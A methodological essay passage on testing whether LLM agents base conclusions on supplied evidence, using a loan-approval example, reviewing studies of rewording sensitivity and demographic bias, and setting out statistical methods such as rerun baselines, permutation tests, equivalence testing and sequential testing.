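The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Nearly all of the effect came from the three Claude models, while four models never gave a forecast and three almost always did. Even a single model's results depended heavily on the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 made forecasts on 45.8% of the full panels in this experiment but on none of the unanswerable questions in another set about cryptocurrency, sport and weather.

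Aggarwal's result shows that the models' willingness to forecast didn't depend on whether the figures were true. Aggarwal concludes that the models respond to the authority of the packaging and not to the information in it. They may respond to the packaging, but the experiment doesn't establish that they ignore the information. A careful reader who believed in market indicators would also treat the real and replaced panels alike, because nothing in the replaced ones looks wrong.

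Other results suggest that the models read the panels closely. They answered 99.9% of questions correctly when the panel contained the answer, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. When the panel belonged to a different company, they made forecasts only 3.5% of the time. Their forecasts also tended to follow recent price movements, so the figures probably influenced the direction of the forecasts.

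Aggarwal uses "commitment" for any forecast, which makes the behaviour sound bolder than it was. If a forecast counts only when it is at least 15 percentage points away from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%, so most of the models were hedging. Their forecasts were still slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

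An evaluator has to change presentation and content separately to tell which one the agent is responding to. In the loan test, the evaluator could add a consultant's glossy market report to the 40% file and leave the income and payments unchanged. The agent should still decline. The evaluator can then remove the report, restore the income to $500,000 in a plain text file, and check that the agent approves.

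## Separating a response to the evidence from ordinary variation

An evaluator who runs an agent once on the original loan file and once on a copy with income cut by 40% can easily misread the result. Suppose an agent ignores income and approves 80% of loans at random. In 16% of paired runs (0.8 × 0.2), it will approve the original and decline the edited file, which looks exactly like a correct response to the cut. An agent that does respond to the cut can also approve both files by chance and appear to be following a template.

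### Two baselines

The simplest remedy is to run the agent many times on the same file. These reruns show how much its output varies when the input stays the same. Comparing the output from the edited file with this baseline accounts for run-to-run variation.

But agents also react to wording. If the evaluator adds a tenant's letter to explain the 40% cut, the agent might react to the extra text and not to the ratio. To control for this, the evaluator can create a rewording baseline by rewriting the original file so that its meaning stays the same and about as much text changes as in the real edit. The agent's conclusions on the reworded file reflect both run-to-run variation and its general sensitivity to changes in text. If its conclusions change more after the cut than after the rewording, that is better evidence that the agent responded to the income.

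Here is how often five imaginary agents might decline the loan in 20 runs on each file.

| Agent | Original file | Reworded file | Income cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the bank's rule | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Decides partly at random | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reacts to wording | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Responds weakly to income | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Approves from a template | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the reworded file, the agent that reacts to wording and the one that responds weakly to income would look the same.

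### How much answers vary when nothing changes

A clinical audit shows why the evaluator has to measure the rerun baseline for each agent. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign urgency levels to emergency patients, then changed each patient's gender and first name. They used a temperature of 0, which minimises random choices. As a test-retest control, they gave Gemini-3-Flash 500 unchanged cases twice. The urgency levels differed in only 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%).

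Young and Matthews ran this control only on Gemini, and on a different hosting service from the main experiment. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed 18.5% of Gemini's answers, while altering both name and gender changed only 11.7%. But they seem to have compared the renamed cases on one service with the original answers from the other. All three edits they tested this way changed 18% to 19% of answers, so the switch of service may explain much of the 18.5%.

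Another part of the audit works as a rough rerun baseline for all five models. In one condition, the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case, which should have left the two texts practically identical.

| Model | Answers that differed after the name and gender swap | Answers that differed with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
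| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews had decided beforehand to attribute rates below 5% to random variation, and they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. The last column suggests that 5% was far too low for some of them. For DeepSeek and Mistral, random variation could account for the whole flip rate, the share of answers that change. (The comparison is only approximate, because a case without an age may be harder to judge and therefore produce more variable answers.)

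However, DeepSeek did respond to the swap. When its answers to the two versions differed, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. With the personal details removed, this ratio was 1.00. Random variation should change the ratings about equally in both directions, so the imbalance is evidence of a response that can't be seen from the flip rate alone. The loan evaluator should likewise count how often the conclusion changes from "approve" to "decline" after a cut and how often it changes the other way.

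### How far harmless rewording moves agents

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared two kinds of edit that should leave the correct answer unchanged. The first kind paraphrased the question or replaced words with synonyms, and the second reordered sentences, changed the layout or added an irrelevant sentence. Ten models, set up as agents that reason in steps, answered 1,530 mathematics and multi-document questions and about 11,150 altered versions.

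Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agents' answers 19.69 percentage points more often than changes in presentation did, when both kinds of edit changed similar amounts of text. Zhang and Guo report only this gap, not the two rates. Since the rate for presentation changes can't be below zero, rewording must have changed at least 19.69% of the answers on average.

The study has no rerun baseline, so some of that fifth may be random. Random variation is a less likely explanation for the gap, since it should affect both kinds of edit. A more serious problem is that the gap differs greatly between models. Leaving out the Qwen models reduces it to 11.10 points. On Qwen2.5-14B, which the researchers held out for a final check, the gap averaged 1.08 points in the four settings where they expected a clear one.

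The rewordings and the scoring also depended on language models. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases, and a slightly larger one checked that they preserved the answer. When another model reviewed 1,486 of the larger model's decisions, the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50). The gap was positive in just 20 of 36 settings. The study is good evidence that harmless rewording can change an agent's answers a lot, but the 19.69-point figure can't be used to predict how much a particular agent's answers will change.

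The choice of null edit for the baseline also matters. Reordering the tenants would be a poor comparison for an edit that rewrites a paragraph, because a new order may affect agents much less than new wording. This is less of a problem in Zhang and Li's biology experiment, where the reversals changed values inside data files and left the prompt alone, so a shuffled data file was a sensible comparison.

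Supporters of the third view, who inspect the analysis, also need baselines. After a rewording, Qwen2.5-14B usually took much the same first action, but from the second step on, its reasoning differed more from the original than it did after a change in presentation. New wording in an agent's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the new income. A ratio of 1.2 is much better evidence, because the agent would have no reason to produce it after a harmless rewording.

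### Comparing a targeted edit with a rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that researchers often mistake a model's general sensitivity to edits for a response to a particular fact. An edit that changes a fact in a text also changes the wording, and a model may react to either.

The study used 919 medical exam cases in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. One version of each case swapped the gendered words. In another, GPT-5.2 reworded a sentence, changing the same share of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. An 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but someone who had seen only the 14.9% might have reported a gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed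 its answer less often, but its rates of 7.4% and 6.0% differed significantly (p = 0.038), so it seems to have responded slightly to gender itself.

The edits being compared should change similar amounts of text. When Yang and colleagues increased the reworded share of each case from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model's flip rate on whether the patient could stay at home rose from 6% to 14%. An evaluator who compared a heavily edited loan file with a lightly reworded one would therefore overestimate the effect of the income.

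The researchers then returned to MedPerturb, an earlier study in which Gourabathina and colleagues reported that a patient's gender and style of writing had more influence on models than on clinicians. They tested four edits, which were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 cases. Combining the four edits, three questions and two models with five measures of change gave 120 tests.

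After correction for multiple testing, only 5 of the 120 tests showed significantly more change from the edit than from the rewording. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question. The rewording changed nearly the same amount of text as the gender edits, but often too little to match the long, colourful ones. The shortfall was usually small, so it probably doesn't explain the five results.

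A test this strict could miss every effect, so Yang and colleagues included a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more than after a rewording. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). The controls show that the method can detect an enormous effect and rarely reacts to a trivial one, but they provide little evidence about effects in between.

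The researchers also tried a rerun baseline, with ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more than they did between repeated runs. But in 12 of those 14, the change did not exceed the rewording baseline on any of the five measures. An evaluator who had only rerun the prompts would have credited the edits with effects that rewording might also have produced. Yang and colleagues caution that the two comparisons used different statistics and that the rewording test is more demanding, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

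Like the flip rate, their main tests are limited because they measure the size of a change but not its direction. In another experiment, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of answering "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 decisions. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes", so a rise of 1.00 raises a probability from 50% to 73%. This effect was not significantly larger than that of a rewording. But rewordings may raise the log-odds for some decisions and lower them for others, while changing the person's race could move most of them in the same direction. A consistent shift matters even if each change is no larger than one from a rewording, as the DeepSeek results on emergency patients illustrate.

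### Shifts that leave the answer the same

When Yang and colleagues have a clear prediction, they test the direction of the change in a model's answer. They asked models whether short biographies described professors or nurses, and swapped the gendered words. For Qwen3-32B, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. With 4,472 biographies, chance could not plausibly explain the shift.

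However, hardly any answers changed, because the shift was only half a unit, while the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the rewording did. An evaluator who counted only changed answers would miss almost all of the effect.

To measure such shifts, an evaluator can compare the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after an edit, and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

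JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. If an agent's probability of approving falls from 95% to 85%, its preferred answer is still "approve" and the flip count is zero, but the JSD is about 0.02. Yang and colleagues calculate the JSD after the targeted edit, subtract the JSD after the matched rewording, and test whether the average difference across cases is above zero.

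In simulations based on their medical data, this method detected moderate effects far more reliably than counting changed answers. The advantage was greatest when the model gave nearly every case the same answer, as a model is likely to do with loan files that mostly deserve approval.

A shift in probability also helps explain an unchanged conclusion. Suppose an agent's probability of approving falls from 99% to 60% after the 40% cut in income. The agent will still usually approve, wrongly, but it is giving income too little weight rather than ignoring it. A templated agent's probability would stay near 99%.

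Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and the probability of the next token is of little use when an agent works through several steps and writes a memo. The evaluator can instead estimate the probability of approval from repeated runs. If the agent approves in 12 of 20 runs, the estimate is 60%.

### A permutation test for written outputs

A memo contains much more than "approve" or "decline". Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test of whether an edit changed such outputs more than chance would. For the loan agent, the test works as follows.

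1. Run the agent k times on the original file and k times on the edited file.
2. Use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to score the similarity of pairs of memos. One set of scores compares the original memos with each other. The other compares original memos with edited ones.
3. Calculate a number T for the difference between the two sets of scores. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
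4. Mix all 2k memos together, deal them at random into two groups of k, and calculate T again as if the groups were the original and edited memos.
5. Repeat the shuffle B times and count how often the shuffled T is at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

If the edit had no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" would be arbitrary, and the real T would be typical of those from shuffled labels. If hardly any shuffle produces a T as large as the real one, the edit probably changed the memos. Shuffling needs no further runs of the agent, which are usually the main expense.

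The result depends heavily on the embedding model. Rauba and colleagues asked a model a healthcare question and then told it to act as, for instance, a doctor or a comedian. Three of the eight roles changed the answers significantly with one embedding model, and all eight did with each of the other three. Longer prompts also made changes harder to detect. No role had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens, and a loan file is likely to be much longer.

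The researchers also suggest testing many edits and plotting how often the test detects a change when it should against how often it detects one when it shouldn't. This resembles the joint score for null and decisive edits, but their test counts any change in the text, whether or not the new answer is right.

### Testing the conclusion separately

That is a serious limitation for detecting templates. If a templated agent repeats the income it is given, every original memo mentions $500,000 and every edited one mentions $300,000. A similarity score over whole memos can pick up this difference, and with enough runs the test may give a very small p-value. The evaluator would then have strong evidence that the memos changed, even though only the repeated figure did.

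The embedding model could also make the opposite mistake. Two long memos about the property might differ only in whether they end with "approve" or "decline". The model could easily score them as nearly identical, even though that is the only difference the bank cares about.

The evaluator should therefore extract the conclusion from each memo and test it separately. Suppose an agent approves the original file in all 20 runs and declines the edited file in 6 runs out of 20. If the edit made no difference, those 6 declines could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The probability that a random shuffle would put them all in the edited group is

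C(20, 6) / C(40, 6) = 38,760 / 3,838,380 ≈ 1%

where C(n, 6) is the number of ways to choose 6 runs from n. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The evaluator should then run the same test against 20 runs on a reworded file, to check that the declines don't come from the extra text.

The same method works for the ratio. If the agent reports 1.2 in every memo on the edited file and still approves, testing will show a clear response in the ratios but none in the conclusions. The agent should respond this way to a sub-threshold edit such as the 10% cut.

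### What a failure to find a response means

Failing to find a response with any of these tests does not show that none exists. With 20 runs on each file and no declines on the original, the agent must decline the edited file at least 5 times for the p-value to drop below 0.05. If the cut raises the agent's true rate of declining from zero to 20%, the agent will still decline fewer than 5 times in 63% of such experiments, and the evaluator will miss a real response.

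A rewording baseline can also hide a response. Yang and colleagues point out that even a careful paraphrase of a medical case may alter its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. Some of the change after a rewording is then a response to meaning, which makes the baseline too high and the effect of the targeted edit harder to detect. They therefore describe their negative results as effects they could not distinguish from those of rewording, not as proof that gender had no effect. To claim that an agent ignored the cut in income, an evaluator needs a test designed to show the absence of a response.

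## How much evidence justifies calling it a failure

If the agent approves the loan after the 40% cut, the bank's rule is enough to show that its memo is wrong. Concluding that the agent approves loans from a template takes more evidence, because an agent that normally follows the rule will sometimes break it.

### What one unchanged conclusion is worth

Suppose a responsive agent, which bases its conclusion on the file, keeps its old conclusion after 20% of sound decisive edits, while a templated agent keeps it after 95%. (These rates and the 10% below are illustrative.) An unchanged conclusion is then 4.75 times as likely from a templated agent as from a responsive one (the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.20).

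The evaluator also needs a prior, which is the probability that the agent is templated before any testing. If the prior is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. Each independent unchanged conclusion multiplies them by 4.75, so after n of them

odds = (1/9) × 4.75ⁿ

| Unchanged conclusions | Odds that the agent is templated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 35% |
| 2 | 2.51 | 71% |
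| 3 | 11.9 | 92% |

After one wrongly unchanged conclusion, it's still more likely that a responsive agent made a mistake than that the agent is using a template. A correct change is stronger evidence in the other direction, because it multiplies the odds that the agent is using a template by 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. If the agent approves three bad loans and then declines a fourth, the probability that it is using a template drops from 92% to 43%.

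The prior matters a lot. An evaluator who starts out 1% sure that an agent's conclusions are templated will be only 52% sure after three unchanged conclusions, while one who starts out 50% sure will be 83% sure after the first.

After a sub-threshold edit, such as the 10% cut, both kinds of agent should approve. If they do so equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that the agent is templated stays at 10% even after a hundred approvals. The ratio reported in the memo can still be informative. If 2% of a responsive agent's memos repeat the old ratio of 2.0 and 90% of a templated agent's do, one stale ratio multiplies the odds by 45 and raises the probability from 10% to 83%, even though the memo's conclusion is correct.

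### Replacing the illustrative rates

Zhang and Li's experiment gives a rough idea of the real rates. On the ten questions where they hid the gene names, the Claude agents had to rely almost entirely on the data, and after a reversal they earned only 4% of the credit for the old answer. With the real names but no files, they answered 87% of the same questions correctly from memory. If a responsive agent gives the old answer 4% of the time and one that answers from memory gives it 87% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 22, and a single unchanged answer raises the probability from 10% to 71%.

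But that ratio is probably too high for questions with real names. On those questions, the agents earned 36% of the credit for the old answer after a reversal, and some of them had read the data and decided it was wrong. If careful agents kept their answers that often, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.4. An evaluator therefore needs to decide whether a sceptical agent that reads the file counts as responsive.

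The calculation also leaves out agents that are neither responsive nor templated. The lenient agent, which uses a cut-off of 1.1, will approve at a ratio of 1.2 about as often as a templated agent. If the evaluator gives each type a prior of 10%, three approvals after 40% cuts make the agent 48% likely to be templated and 48% likely to be lenient. The evaluator can tell them apart with a 50% cut, but not with more 40% cuts.

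### Doubtful edits

Defective edits weaken the evidence, because a responsive agent should keep its conclusion after them. If a share d of the edits is defective and a responsive agent keeps its conclusion after 95% of those, its overall rate of unchanged conclusions is

0.20(1 − d) + 0.95d

| Chance that an edit is defective | Rate for a responsive agent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a template after three unchanged conclusions |
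|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.75 | 92% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 3.5 | 82% |
| 20% | 35% | 2.7 | 69% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 1.7 | 33% |

The last row is realistic for careless edits, since reviewers in Turk's study flagged more than half of the surgery cases they checked as medically incoherent.

This table assumes that each edit is sound or defective independently of the others, which is often too optimistic. Suppose all three edits depend on the evaluator's reading of the bank's policy on management fees, and there is a 20% chance that the reading is wrong. The edits are then either all sound or all defective. Three unchanged conclusions raise the probability of a template only to 35%, about as much as one sound edit would. Adding more edits of this kind can never raise it above 36%, because a mistaken reading of the policy would explain every approval. Asking the bank about the fees would be much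 more useful than adding edits.

### When a difference is not significant

An agent can respond substantially to an edit even when the result isn't statistically significant. If it approves the original loan file in all 20 runs and declines the file with the 40% cut in 4 of 20, the shuffling test gives p = 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 limit. But the 95% confidence interval for how often the agent declines the edited file is 6% to 44%, so it may be catching almost half of these bad loans.

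With too few runs, a significant result is impossible. Suppose an evaluator runs the agent three times on the original file and three times on the edited version, and the agent approves the original every time and declines the edited version every time. The p-value is 1/20, which is not below 0.05. An evaluator who checked only for significance would mistake this perfect response for no response.

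It helps to start by assuming that the agent responds properly. If the agent declined 80% of the edited files, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer declines in 20 runs would be less than one in a million. So the evaluator can confidently say that this agent responds too rarely, but can't say that it never responds. Starting from this assumption also means that the evaluator can't call the agent a failure when there is too little data, which seems right when the evaluator is making an accusation.

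Software testers do something similar with programs whose output is partly random. In 2007, Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing, which combines metamorphic relations with hypothesis tests. A single pair of outputs may break a relation by chance, so the tester checks whether the relation holds for the outputs as a group. For example, an agent that works out income from messy accounts may report a slightly different ratio each time, but after a 40% cut, its average ratio should still be 0.6 times the original average. If the result differs from 0.6 by more than chance can explain, the agent has made an error.

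*Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2025) reports that Guderlei and Mayer's case study tested a mathematical function in simulation software. Rehman and Izurieta applied the idea to two image classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training starts from random values, so two copies of a classifier with the same code and data can give different answers. The researchers therefore trained each classifier several times and compared the results as a group. With seven relations, they caught 85.71% of the faults they had planted in the code.

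The evaluator also needs to interpret the result of a hypothesis test. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Testing randomized software by means of statistical hypothesis tests*, pointed out that earlier work on random software had used such tests without interpreting their results. For the loan agent, the evaluator should explain whether a significant result means the agent responded, responded too rarely, or only changed its memos.

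### Showing that there is no meaningful response

Before claiming that an agent doesn't respond, the evaluator has to set a margin below which a response rate is too low to matter. If the margin is 10% and the whole confidence interval for the agent's response rate lies below it, the evaluator can say that the agent has practically no response. Statisticians call this approach equivalence testing.

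An equivalence test usually has to rule out a meaningful difference in both directions. After a cut in income, only additional declines count as a response, so the evaluator needs to rule out a difference in just one direction. Medical researchers often do the same. *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance based on an international agreement in 2000, notes that most so-called equivalence trials test only whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin.

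The calculation is simple when an agent never responds. If its true response rate is p, the chance of no responses to n independent decisive edits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Decisive edits with no response | Upper limit on the response rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |

For larger samples with no events, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this formula when someone reports a series of operations with no complications. A surgeon with no disasters in 30 operations can't rule out a risk of about 10%. Likewise, an agent that keeps its conclusion after all 30 decisive edits could still have a response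 rate of almost 10%.

Three unchanged conclusions made a template 92% likely in the earlier calculation, but here they are consistent with a response rate as high as 63%. The results differ because the earlier calculation considered only two kinds of agent, one that responds 80% of the time and one that responds 5%. The upper limit allows for any rate, including 50%.

Just one decline in 30 edits raises the upper limit to 15%, above the 10% margin. An evaluator who wants to allow for one chance decline and stay within the margin needs 46 edits.

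The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results and choose it to suit the claim. A margin of 50% may be enough to show that an agent responds less often than it should, but showing that it ignores income requires a much smaller one. In drug trials, the FDA guidance bases the margin on the smallest effect that the existing drug reliably has, because with a larger margin a new drug could pass without working at all.

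### Whether the test could have found a response

If a trial finds no difference between a drug and a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't detect that it does. The FDA guidance uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. To check for it, the guidance recommends a three-arm trial, in which some patients receive the new drug, some a placebo and some a drug already known to work. If the known drug does no better than the placebo, the trial provides little evidence that the new drug doesn't work.

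The loan test can also have three arms, with the original file as the placebo, the 40% cut as the new drug and the 90% cut as the positive control. But a templated agent will approve even the file with the 90% cut, so that approval could mean either that the agent is at fault or that the test is broken.

The evaluator can settle this by giving the same files to an agent known to follow the rule. If that agent declines the edited files, they contain enough information for a correct response. Other agents in the same test can also serve this purpose because, according to the guidance, a trial that finds a difference between treatments has shown its sensitivity. Zhang and Li's replacement of gene names with codes was a particularly good check because the same agents then responded to the same reversals.

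The method of analysis can fail as well. When Yang and colleagues simulated a model that gave the same answer in 99 cases out of 100, two of their five measures never detected an effect, however large it was.

The FDA guidance also warns that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial than those who hope to find one, because sloppy work tends to hide differences. An evaluator who wants to expose a templated agent also hopes to find no difference. If an edit leaves the old income on page 4, the agent opens the wrong file, or a script records "decline unless the seller provides a guarantee" as an approval, the agent will look more templated than it is. Someone who doesn't expect the agent to fail should check the edits and the scoring.

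### Why new edits are worth more than reruns

The likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent. If something in an edited file always leads the agent to approve it, five approvals of that file are no more evidence than one. They raise the probability of a template from 10% to 35%, not to the 99.6% that multiplying all five ratios would give.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a within-edit correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs on the same edit are no more alike than runs on different edits, and 1 if they always agree. With m edits and k runs of each, the number of independent results they are worth is about

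mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten edits with five runs each make 50 runs. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same edit, is 0.6, those runs are equivalent to 50/3.4, or about 15, independent results. More reruns add little, because ten edits can never give the equivalent of more than 10/0.6, or about 17. Running 50 different edits once each takes the same number of runs and gives 50 independent results, provided the edits are independent of each other.

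No responses in 50 independent runs would put the upper limit on the response rate at 6%. If the 50 runs provide only as much information as 15 independent ones, the limit is 18%.

A correlation of 0.6 between reruns of the same question isn't unusually high. Zhang and Li ran each model three times on each of 18 reversed questions, and Opus 5.5 followed the reversal in 59% of its 54 runs. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 46% to 72%. Zhang and Li resampled whole questions, because reruns of the same question tend to agree, and got 39% to 80%, which is about as wide as the interval from 22 independent runs. The same rough calculation gives 20 or 21 runs for the other four models. These figures imply correlations between 0.7 and 0.9, so the second and third runs added very little to the estimates of how often each model follows reversals.

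Different edits can also give overlapping evidence. If an agent recognises the famous office tower, it may approve that loan after any edit to the file. The evaluator should spread the edits over many properties and vary the causes of the changes, such as a lost tenant in one file and higher running costs in another. Rerunning the same file is still the right choice when the bank wants to know how an agent handles that file.

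### Testing many agents and stopping early

An evaluator who tests many agents will eventually call a responsive one a failure by mistake. If a responsive agent has a 20% chance of keeping its conclusion after a decisive edit, it has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of keeping it after all three edits in a test. If the evaluator counts that result as a failure, the chance of at least one mistake among 20 responsive agents is 15%. Requiring four unchanged conclusions instead of three lowers that chance to 3%.

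The simplest general remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 agents and an overall limit of 5%, each agent's p-value has to be below 0.25%. This makes real failures harder to detect, so Rauba and colleagues suggest running each test more times to compensate. Their formula implies that each of 20 tests needs about 1.9 times as many runs as a single test would, for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect.

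A company that screens its agents before a closer review may accept some false positives. Suppose it has 200 agents, 20 of which are templated, and flags any that keep their conclusions after two decisive edits. It will flag about 18 of the templated agents and 7 of the responsive ones. That may be fine for choosing which agents to investigate, but it would be unfair to publish the list as verdicts.

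The same problem arises when an evaluator tries many edits on one agent and reports only the worst result. A responsive agent has an 89% chance of keeping its conclusion after at least one of ten decisive edits. If the evaluator keeps adding edits until three leave the conclusion unchanged, even a responsive agent will eventually reach three, after 15 edits on average.

An evaluator can validly stop early by using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every result and stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits. To accuse at most about 1% of responsive agents and clear at most about 10% of templated ones, the evaluator accuses the agent when the ratio reaches 90 and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.1.

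With the illustrative rates, three unchanged conclusions in a row give a likelihood ratio of 107, which is enough to accuse the agent of templating. A correct change on the first attempt gives about 0.06, which is enough to clear it. If the agent keeps its conclusion once and then changes it correctly, the ratio is 0.3 and testing continues. The method works because the evaluator counts every result, including those that favour the agent. Each step needs a new independent edit, since rerunning the same file would make the ratio grow too fast.

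### The costs of being wrong

How sure the evaluator should be depends on what happens next. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a templated agent. Accusing the agent has the lower expected cost if the probability that it is templated is greater than

F / (F + M)

| What the bank is deciding | Illustrative costs | Probability needed | Unchanged conclusions needed from a 10% prior |
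|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a lending officer should read the agent's memos | M is 99 times F | 1% | None |
| Whether to replace the agent with an equally good one | F equals M | 50% | Two |
| Whether to cancel the supplier's contract | F is 9 times M | 90% | Three |
| Whether to accuse the supplier publicly | F is 99 times M | 99% | Five |

In the first row, the bank should have an officer read the memos before anyone tests the agent, because a bad loan costs much more than the officer's time. In the other rows, the bank can also postpone the decision and run another edit. This usually makes sense when an edit is cheap.

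These decisions need a realistic estimate of the response rate, and the 95% upper limit isn't one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an agent has responded to none of 30 decisive edits, and the bank wants to know how many of its next 1,000 bad applications the agent will decline. With the upper limit, the bank would expect about 95. It would expect about 31 if it assumed that every response rate was equally likely before the test, and about 16 if it used the Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" assumption. Using the upper limit to be cautious would therefore make the bank expect too many declines and underestimate its losses. The paper recommends using all the available information to form the prior and keeping the full range of uncertainty.

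### A verdict on one output and a verdict on an agent

One wrong memo is weak evidence about how an agent usually behaves, and a verdict on the agent is weak evidence about any one memo. If 95% of loan applications deserve approval, an agent that approves everything will be right 95% of the time. Its supplier could truthfully advertise that accuracy, but the bank would be wrong to rely on the agent to detect bad loans.

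It is even harder to say that a particular correct memo came from a template. The evaluator can test how the agent responds to edited versions of the file, but those are different runs. On the PECAM1 question, for example, Zhang and Li classed two of GPT-5.6-Terra's three correct answers as elimination and one as recall, because only two of its runs on the swapped data switched to PAX7. But every run started afresh, so no original run was linked to any one swapped run. With a different pairing, a different original answer would have been classed as recall. The results therefore show how the agent tends to handle the question, but not how it reached any one of those answers.

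A verdict on an agent should also specify the model, the instructions and the type of task. An agent that ignores changes in income may respond well to missing documents, and a new version of the model may behave differently in both cases.

### What to report

Zhang and Li recommend that benchmarks include a verified withdrawal and reversal for each question, and report evidence-grounded accuracy and the no-data baseline alongside ordinary accuracy. For a claim that an agent has failed to respond to evidence, a report should contain at least the following:

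1. The agent's model, version, tools and exact instructions, including whether it could set the supplied evidence aside.
2. Every edit the evaluator ran, including those that produced the expected response, with the reference rule, the correct conclusion and the expected derived quantities. The evaluator should record these before the first run.
3. Who checked the edits, how many they rejected and how likely it is that some of the rest are defective.
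4. The number of files, edits and runs, and the rule for deciding when to stop. The report should also give the number of agents tested and any correction for testing several.
5. Results for the unchanged, reworded and null versions, and for the positive control. If the agent didn't respond to the positive control, the report should say whether another agent did.
6. Evidence that the agent opened the right files and had no other source of answers. Zhang and Li, for example, audited all 2,944 of their runs for access to anything outside the task files and flagged none.
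7. Counts for each edit, and a confidence interval that doesn't treat reruns as independent. Conclusions, derived quantities and explained refusals each need their own count.
8. The margin for any claim that the agent doesn't respond, and the prior, likelihood ratio and costs behind any verdict that depends on them.

The wording of the verdict should match the evidence.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
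|---|---|
| One unchanged conclusion after a sound decisive edit | This output is wrong |
| Unchanged conclusions in most reruns of that edit | The agent usually gets this file wrong |
| More unchanged conclusions than a responsive agent would produce, across many independent edits | The agent responds too rarely to this kind of evidence |
| A response rate whose upper limit is below the margin, in a test that could have detected a response | The agent has practically no response to this kind of evidence |
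| All of the above, with stale ratios or no sign of a new calculation in the log | The agent's conclusions are probably templated |
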